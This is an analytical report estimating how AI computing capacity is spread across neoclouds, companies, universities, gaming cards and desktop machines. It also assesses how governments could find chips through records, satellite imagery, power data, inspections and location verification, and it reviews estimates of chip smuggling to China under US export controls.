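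Nobody has counted the AI chips in the world's universities. If 3,000 universities have an average of 150 A100s each, and the 100 best equipped have another 1,000 H100e each, the total is about 250,000 H100e. Any total from 100,000 to 400,000 seems reasonable, and even 400,000 is less than 1 percent of the world's stock.

University chips are nevertheless spread over many places. Many universities have a central cluster as well as servers that belong to individual departments or research groups, sometimes in a converted office or storeroom. If each university keeps its chips in one to three rooms, there are 3,000 to 10,000 such rooms in total.

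### Companies with their own servers

Tesla is one of the few companies outside the cloud and AI industries to say how much AI computing power it owns. It told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, mostly to develop self-driving software. Air Street Press puts Cortex, Tesla's main cluster, at roughly 66,000 H100e. Both figures could be right if the rest is in other clusters, but Tesla doesn't explain how it calculates H100 equivalents.

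AI developers sometimes buy hardware too. By July 2026, the French AI company Mistral was running a system of 13,800 of the newest Blackwells in France, or about 34,500 H100e. Owners with almost all their capacity at well-known sites can also have smaller sites elsewhere. Nearly everything xAI owns is in Memphis, but it reportedly also built a data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs.

Tesla and Mistral are among the largest of very many owners in this category. A bank, hospital or drug company may buy one or two eight-chip servers because it doesn't want to send private data to a cloud, or because it uses the chips so constantly that renting would cost more. These buyers rarely announce their purchases, and they often buy from a server maker or reseller, so they don't appear by name in Nvidia's accounts.

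*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that about 60 percent of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, or 6,000 to 18,000, belonged to the company whose hardware they housed. Most of these company data centers probably had no accelerators in 2023, and nobody knows how many have added some since.

That estimate also counts only sites of at least 100 kilowatts, so it could leave out a room with nine eight-chip H100 servers, or 72 chips. Perhaps 5,000 to 50,000 company sites have at least one accelerator server.

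The capacity estimate is no more reliable. If neoclouds had 50 to 70 percent of the 3.4 million H100e that Epoch AI could not assign, other owners had between 1 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That includes chips held by the laboratories and universities, and at least some of the smuggled chips. After subtracting these and allowing for growth in 2026, companies might have 1 to 3 million H100e of their own. The true figure could be outside that range if the neocloud share is wrong.

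### Gaming cards

AI researchers often use gaming cards. Air Street Press projects that the RTX 4090, a gaming card, will appear in AI papers 6,557 times in 2026, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200 combined. Paper counts are a poor measure of computing capacity, because an experiment on one card and a month's work on a thousand H100s can each produce one paper. But they do show that people can do real AI research on gaming hardware.

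Nvidia doesn't publish sales of individual gaming models, so this estimate starts from the whole market for desktop graphics cards. Makers have recently shipped about 35 million cards a year, or around 140 million since the RTX 4090 went on sale in late 2022. The top models cost $1,600 or more, so they probably made up only 2 to 5 percent of these. If that assumed share is right, there are about 3 to 7 million RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, the newer top model.

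An RTX 4090 counts as about a third of an H100e and an RTX 5090 as a little over 0.4. If the average is 0.37 H100e, the paper capacity of all these cards is:

3 to 7 million cards × 0.37 = 1.1 to 2.6 million H100e

That is several times what universities have. Adding the weaker cards would raise the total a lot. If an average graphics card has 5 to 10 percent of an H100's speed, all 140 million together would equal 7 to 14 million H100e, or up to about 30 percent of the accelerator stock.

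This capacity is much less useful than it sounds, mainly because of memory. A language model consists of many numbers called parameters, and at 8 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes. A model that size fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. It would barely fit on three RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each, leaving almost no space for the text the model was working on, so the owner would need four.

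Training takes far more memory than running a model, because the computer also has to store how each parameter is changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter. For 70 billion parameters, the minimum number of chips is:

- H100s: 70 billion × 16 bytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 14
- RTX 4090s: 70 billion × 16 bytes ÷ 24 gigabytes ≈ 47

These 47 cards would need to exchange data constantly, but they do so slowly. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server. An RTX 4090 has to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 64. One set of updates for a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 0.04 seconds over an H100's link, 0.6 seconds through an expansion slot, and 27 minutes between houses over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second. Researchers have developed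 ways to send updates less often, but these close only part of the gap.

Power limits also keep the cards spread out. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so a standard American household circuit can run at most three, plus the computer that holds them. Someone who collected hundreds of cards would need an industrial power supply to run them all at once, and the collection would then look much like a small data center.

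The cards are better suited to running small models and to work that divides into many independent pieces. A thousand people with one card each could each run a copy of the same 20-billion-parameter model without their cards exchanging data.

### Desktop AI machines

Some newer desktop computers instead have a lot of memory but modest computing speed. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a box small enough to sit beside a monitor, has 128 gigabytes of memory but only about an eighth of an H100's 8-bit speed. The most powerful version of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes. Air Street Press projects that Apple's chips will appear 998 times in 2026 papers, more than twice as often as AMD's, probably because researchers like to run models on their own computers.

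These machines can hold models that no gaming card could, but they run them slowly. To produce each word, or piece of a word, the computer has to read the parameters it uses from memory, which sets a limit on its speed:

maximum words per second = memory speed ÷ amount of data read per word

A DGX Spark reads 273 gigabytes per second from memory. If it has to read 100 gigabytes to produce each word of a model's output, it can produce at most 2.7 words per second, while the Mac Studio, at 819 gigabytes per second, can produce about eight. Many recent models run several times faster because they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word. One person could work comfortably with such a machine, but a company could not serve thousands of customers with it.

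Neither company publishes sales figures for these machines. Half a million DGX Sparks, which is surely a generous guess, would add only about 60,000 H100e. Desktop machines hardly affect the total, but they matter to anyone who wants to stop people from running existing AI models, because a single machine is enough to run one.

Workstation cards make it harder to separate gaming cards from accelerators. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, released in 2025, is closely related to the company's gaming cards but has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. An engineer may have one under a desk, and a small cloud may have eight in a server.

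### Rental marketplaces and second-hand chips

Some companies that rent out chips don't own them. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes a market with brokers, platforms and aggregators as well as ordinary clouds, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers platforms such as Runpod, Prime Intellect and Shadeform. On some marketplaces, a customer can rent a single machine from an owner they have never heard of. Nanos and colleagues report that users have compared this to "Russian Roulette", because the machine might have bad drivers, a failing disk or a poor internet connection.

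Marketplaces make it worthwhile for small owners to keep their chips running. They also create some useful records, because a marketplace has to pay each owner and send the customer's work to a particular machine. A government that obtained those records would probably learn about many owners who aren't in any sales database. However, an account name isn't always the owner's real name, and the records wouldn't include people who never rent out their chips.

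Second-hand sales are harder to follow. Estimates of ownership start from the first buyer, so they become less accurate each time a server changes hands. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet, which would be about 8,500 GPUs, including A100s and gaming-type cards. Some may have been scrapped, and others may be in universities or small clouds on other continents.

Nobody knows how much has moved this way, but even a small share could matter. Makers had sold about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023. If a tenth of that has since gone to unrecorded owners, those owners hold 160,000 H100e, more than the 100,000 used earlier as an example of what a rival AI might need.

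High demand has probably limited the second-hand market. According to measuredai, the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026, even though much better chips were available by then. At that price, an eight-chip server rented 80 percent of the time brings in almost $150,000 a year, so its owner has little reason to sell. If rents fall, or if hyperscalers need the electricity for newer chips, many H100s could reach the market at once.

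### Most of the capacity, or most of the places

The table lists the groups by capacity, with each group's rank in parentheses. Government-backed projects have no row because the neocloud figure includes most of their chips. The accelerator stock does not include gaming cards or desktop machines.

| Group | Capacity, million H100e | Separate places | Typical holding | Large example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
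| Neoclouds | 5–8 (1st) | 300–1,000 (5th) | Up to a few thousand chips | 42,000 H200s, CoreWeave | Good for CoreWeave, weak for the rest |
| Companies with their own servers | 1–3 (2nd) | 5,000–50,000 (3rd) | One or a few servers | About 66,000 H100e, Tesla | Very weak |
| High-end gaming cards | 1.1–2.6 (3rd) | Millions (1st) | One card | None known | Assumed share of the market |
| Public laboratories | 0.3–0.6 (4th) | 100–300 (6th) | Hundreds to thousands of chips | 63,700 chips, Aurora | Good, except for China and secret systems |
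| Universities | 0.1–0.4 (5th) | 3,000–10,000 (4th) | Dozens to hundreds of chips | About 500 Blackwells, Florida | Surveys of a few countries |
| Desktop AI machines | Under 0.1 (6th) | Perhaps hundreds of thousands (2nd) | One machine | None known | Very weak |

Unless several of the estimates are badly wrong, the neoclouds have more capacity than all the other groups in this section combined. They are also in fewer places than any group except the public laboratories. Desktop machines have the least capacity but are in the second-largest number of places. An actor trying only to seize or destroy as much capacity as possible would target the neoclouds after the hyperscalers, and a few hundred site visits might be enough to reach most of their chips.

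The companies and universities would then still have between 1.1 and 3.4 million H100e, in 8,000 to 60,000 places. If they had 2.2 million H100e in 25,000 places, the average place would have about 90 H100e, or eleven ordinary H100 servers. If the actor missed about 1,100 such places, 100,000 H100e would remain. Missing about 270,000 gaming cards would leave the same capacity, and that is at most a tenth of the high-end cards that probably exist.

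## Finding the chips

Anyone trying to find every AI chip would start with paperwork, because it is cheap and can lead to a single server. They would then use satellites, electricity records and inspectors to find what the paperwork missed. Together these methods should find most sites with more than about 10,000 H100e, as long as nobody is hiding them. They work much less well for the thousands of server rooms at universities and ordinary companies. Chips that report their approximate location could help find those, but this would miss many of the chips already sold.

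### Paper trails

Nvidia knows which server maker received each chip, the server maker knows its customer, and customs agencies record what crosses a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that governments use customs data to follow the key components of large AI facilities. Sales records can cover individual chips, but they go out of date if the buyer moves or sells the server.

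*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips such records can trace. The data don't name an owner for about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of that too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, though this estimate is a judgment. The stock has more than doubled since the end of 2025, and the same share of today's stock would be 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e. Even with a complete list of owners, investigators would still need to find the addresses of their buildings.

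Purchasing records sometimes show where chips are. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from an American research group that investigates illicit trade, lists contracts at Chinese universities, including one for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a much bigger find by Bloomberg in investment documents, tenders and filings. One company planned to install 625 servers with 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers. But a plan doesn't prove that any chips arrived, and private buyers usually don't have to publish their orders.

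Suppliers of other equipment have records too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a data center needs many specialised components besides chips, so the firms that sell them could help expose an undeclared site.

Company disclosures tend to cover big projects and company totals, not installations as small as a room with two servers. Epoch AI could use OpenAI's statement of its total power to estimate how much computing capacity OpenAI used, but not how many chips were in each of the data centers it rented.

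Building permits are better for finding particular sites. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and an application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, though Epoch AI finds this less reliable at the largest sites. Hospitals and factories have generators too, so a small permit by itself is weak evidence of a data center.

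Grid connections are harder to look up. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no public, downloadable queue of data-center projects like the one it has for power plants. Developers also apply through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Outside the United States, many local governments publish no permits at all, which helps explain why Epoch AI's database has so few Chinese sites.

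### The 15 percent that researchers had found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million H100e, or around 15 percent of the capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the estimate correctly, but TechSpot then reversed its meaning, reporting that the 15 percent was in facilities so obscure that no news story or database mentioned them.

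The 15 percent was the share that Epoch AI had cataloged, and most of the other 85 percent wasn't secret. Epoch AI started with a few of the biggest American sites and has since raised its coverage to 46 percent of running capacity. It expects to miss some obscure sites and warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, but the 15 percent figure doesn't measure how much they hold.

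### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually get a rough location from another source before they turn to satellite images. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and for buildings like those Amazon had built in Indiana. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

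From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together usually distinguish it. The cooling units are the most useful sign, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that the owner has to remove.

The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The next steps are:

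IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 1,450 watts per chip. One megawatt of IT power therefore supports roughly 700 H100s.

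At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists the flow of cooling water rather than the capacity, and that flow is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts using standard conversions.

If the cooling overhead is 1.1, an illustrative assumption, the building could support about 191 megawatts of IT equipment. That is enough to power about 132,000 H100s or about 85,000 B300s. The B300s would count as 211,000 H100e, so the estimate would be 60 percent higher for the same fans on the roof.

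Fan speed can matter even more. A faster fan moves more air and removes more heat, but a satellite image shows only the fan's size. Based on product specifications, the real cooling capacity could be up to twice the model's estimate or as little as half. Because the formulas only multiply and divide, the chip count would be off by the same factor. The estimate of 132,000 H100s could therefore correspond to a true number anywhere from 66,000 to 264,000.

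In practice, the errors seem much smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But the researchers had adjusted the model using some of those comparisons, so errors at new sites could easily be larger. They also mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was absurd for a building of that size.

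Researchers get better results by combining evidence. For each building at Stargate Abilene, six sources gave total power figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Researchers are often less certain about the type of chip, because they usually have to assume it matches the owner's recent purchases.

That assumption matters more as a site's owner replaces its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e, from four models of TPU. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds, while computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its present level, so an analyst who knew the power but assumed the old mix of chips would miss most of the increase in capacity.

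### What satellites miss

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used two sites to test what ordinary satellite photographs can show. Its author, Christina Krawec, is an imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch AI's database.

The first site was a 100-megawatt data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an investigator who believed the original schedule would have counted chips before the building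 was ready to house them.

Krawec identified three substations at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, and a newer one was about the same size, so it probably had the same capacity, which the utility later confirmed. Photographs taken from a plane had shown 35 gas turbines there when xAI had sought permits for only 15. Krawec thinks the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images.

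She considers the photographs good for following construction at a known address, but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. The buildings can look too generic, clouds block the view, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each. Some cooling equipment is indoors, and some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, writing that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, which they treat as roughly 10,000 H100e. Their evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect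 smaller sites.

The two views are compatible, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, 50 of which are data centers, and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the 50 real sites. Someone would have to check every flagged building, probably with permits, electricity records or a visit. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so even a confirmed data center may have no AI chips in it.

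### Power and heat

Smaller sites look more ordinary. The table uses 1,450 watts per H100. Its cooling descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and its data center counts are 2023 estimates from Pilz and Heim that include sites of every kind.

| H100s | IT power | Typical cooling outside | Data centers at or above roughly this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 MW | Large plants or many rows of units | 110–225 |
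| 10,000 | 14.5 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 145 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |
| 16 | 23 kW | Nothing distinctive | Unknown |

Sixteen H100s, or two servers, draw about as much power as two electric cars on home chargers. Many shops and small offices use that much. A hundred chips use about as much electricity as a typical medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those.

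Cooling towers make higher-power data centers stand out because small buildings rarely have them. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. Data centers below 5 to 10 megawatts generally use other cooling equipment because towers aren't economical at that scale.

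Thermal images can also help identify data centers. A data center tends to stay at a steady temperature day and night because its chips and cooling never stop, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could use this pattern within a year. The photographs in Krawec's study couldn't show temperature, but she suggests trying thermal images next. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, which should be fine enough to pick out a building but not to identify the machines in it.

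Electricity records can also help identify data centers, because their demand stays nearly flat overnight while most commercial buildings use much less power. But refrigerated warehouses, paper mills and Bitcoin mines have nearly flat demand too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and meter readings alone can't distinguish them from AI sites. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could block.

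A meter measures the power a site uses, which is usually less than its capacity. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a reading of 7 megawatts might come from a site built for about 9 to 12 megawatts. Chips that are idle or in storage would barely affect the reading.

All these methods detect megawatts, not computing capacity, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site holds about 6,900 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 11,000 if they are B300s. Unless detection improves, the largest AI system that satellites could miss will therefore grow with each generation of chips.

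Proposed treaties often set limits much lower than that. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban clusters above a certain speed, equivalent to about 5,000 H100e in one and 50,000 in the other. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding clusters that exceed the higher limit. But the same two proposals would also require licenses for clusters starting at about 50 and 500 H100e, and a third would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s. Enforcing these lower limits would require another way to find clusters.

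### Inspectors and informants

An inspector can find a single server inside a building, but needs a reason to visit and permission to enter. Baker and colleagues suggest using inspections to follow up on suspicious images, supplier records and social media posts, and to check declared data centers for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan some of its nuclear inspections.

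Inspectors can also look for explanations that make no sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

Informants can report sites that no camera would notice. Large projects are more exposed to them, because they need builders, electricians, technicians and researchers. As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is:

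chance of a report = 1 − 0.99^(number of people)

The chance is about 87 percent a year with 200 people and about 18 percent with 20. People don't act independently, though, because they watch each other and fear the same punishment, and an informant may be wrong or have a grudge. But small sites still produce fewer leads because they have fewer staff and attract less attention, as Koopmanschap and Barten also argue.

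An ordinary university or hospital has no reason to hide its chips and would probably report them if asked in writing. Legally requiring the thousands of small owners to declare their hardware might reveal more of their chips than satellites could. Inspectors could visit a sample of owners to estimate how many had told the truth.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let a chip give evidence of its location without a visit. The usual proposal uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

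maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers of that server. The chip can't be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away. Light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer. Replies to servers in several cities narrow the area further.

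A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because network traffic also causes delays. The method can only narrow a chip's location to a region. That could be precise enough for an export official checking whether a chip is still in Malaysia, but not for an inspector choosing between two buildings in Kuala Lumpur. The method can check a single chip, but only if it is running and connected.

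The timing is easier than keeping the key inside the chip. If the key got out, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart call the protocols relatively straightforward but think current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering.

In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional monitoring software that could estimate a chip's location from reply times. It planned to start with Blackwells, which have stronger security features than Hoppers and A100s. By the end of 2025, Blackwells made up less than a fifth of all accelerators sold but about two fifths of the computing capacity. Nvidia's software also wouldn't cover chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei. This hardly matters for Google and Amazon, because until recently each company kept nearly all of its own chips. A bigger problem is that owners with something to hide are unlikely to install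 optional software.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the law might never require chips to report their location.

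People disagree about whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster and the industry both have an interest in the answer.

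Others worry that the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would require "periodic" audits, which needn't be random or unannounced, and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

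By early December 2026, the bill still wasn't law. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Rehman expected a final text that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. His endorsement improves the prospects for chip legislation generally, but it doesn't guarantee that the defense bill will include this measure.

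Even a strict version would cover only a minority of the world's chips. The committee's text applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, while about three quarters of AI computing capacity is probably in the United States.

### A register of chips

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine include a registry of chip locations. Under the strictest designs, every new chip would be registered at the factory, and officials would track it through testing and packaging to an approved data center.

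New chips are relatively easy to register because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to stop its production. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think tracking new chips is feasible, but they do not address the legal and commercial obstacles or whether the United States and China would trust each other's records.

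Anyone who started a registry today would still have to find the chips already sold. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. Their number would barely fall, though, because few would have failed. The smaller share might reassure a government that wants to stay ahead of a secret project, but it wouldn't help someone who needs the number of unregistered chips to be close to zero.

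### The chance of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but they don't give a probability. Their estimate of about a million unaccounted-for H100e sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though there's no reason to suppose that all those chips are in one place or that anyone is hiding them.

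*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives a more specific estimate. In the scenario, which the group recommends, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, the estimate's 80 percent interval is that it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment quotes this estimate on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions.

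For the stock in early December 2026, that range would be about 50,000 to 700,000 H100e. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently, and the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects. The estimate also allows for cases where a government strongly suspects, with good reason, that a site exists but has no proof.

The group is fairly confident that such a project would come to light later. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million. The group thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of that size even with today's methods. It is more confident that they would detect it by 2040, with help from better lie detectors and ways to check what chips are doing.

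Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare. That figure looks optimistic, since small sites may well hold more than 1 percent.

None of these estimates gives a typical time to discovery, but satellites had many chances to photograph the largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 before they were finished. Those sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Noticing the construction is easier than knowing what it is for. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials, which could have been for many kinds of building.

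## What chip smuggling shows about losing track

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. It has legal authority over Nvidia, whose chips provide two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and it can imprison people who break its rules. Smugglers still took chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s to China in 2024 and 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). No other government has tried to control where AI chips go on this scale, so the export controls are the closest existing test of a worldwide search.

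### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chips. Its 2022 rules required a license to sell China any chip above certain performance limits, and BIS tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025, the department also required a license for the H20, Nvidia's export-grade chip for China. It lifted that requirement in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

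In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. This left companies unsure whether they needed a license to supply Chinese-owned data centers outside China. BIS didn't confirm that they did until May 31, 2026, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the intervening year, and the guidance didn't require anyone to stop using chips already exported.

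Meanwhile, the US loosened its controls on sales to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export H200s.

The latest rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million on the rule's own performance scale. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,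 with an exception for American companies' own operations there.

Before this rule, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips abroad without breaking the law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes one that did so by carrying its training data to Malaysia by hand. The smuggling estimates don't include chips rented this way, only those that physically entered China.

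### How many chips got through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the first detailed estimate. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, though it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated smuggling through small shell companies and through cloud companies that act as fronts, and based the volumes on cases that journalists had reported. They also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Taken at face value, these implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

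Epoch AI's estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two calculations. One starts from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e:

capacity smuggled = capacity alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The result is about 530,000 H100e, which implies that Epoch AI counts only about half of the alleged capacity as having arrived. If that share is held fixed, a detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million H100e, and a rate of 80 percent about 170,000.

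The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from a couple of hundred to 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the result is about 700,000 H100e. Averaging the two calculations gives the central figure of 660,000.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a third estimate. The table lists all three in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversions. The world shares are calculated from the world stock at the end of each period, which already includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia originally sold them.

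| Estimate | Period | Smuggled capacity (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of Chinese holdings | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 6–10% of capacity acquired that year | 1.5% |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 29% | 2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 37% | 3.2% |

CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 6 percent of Chinese holdings for running models and 10 percent for training them, though either share could be several times higher. For the other two estimates, the share is smuggled chips divided by the total of smuggled and lawful chips, with lawful holdings of about 1.1 million H100e. By Epoch AI's central estimate, China got more Nvidia capacity from smugglers than from Nvidia's official sales, which Epoch AI puts at about 400,000 H100e since 2022.

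The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst began with the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

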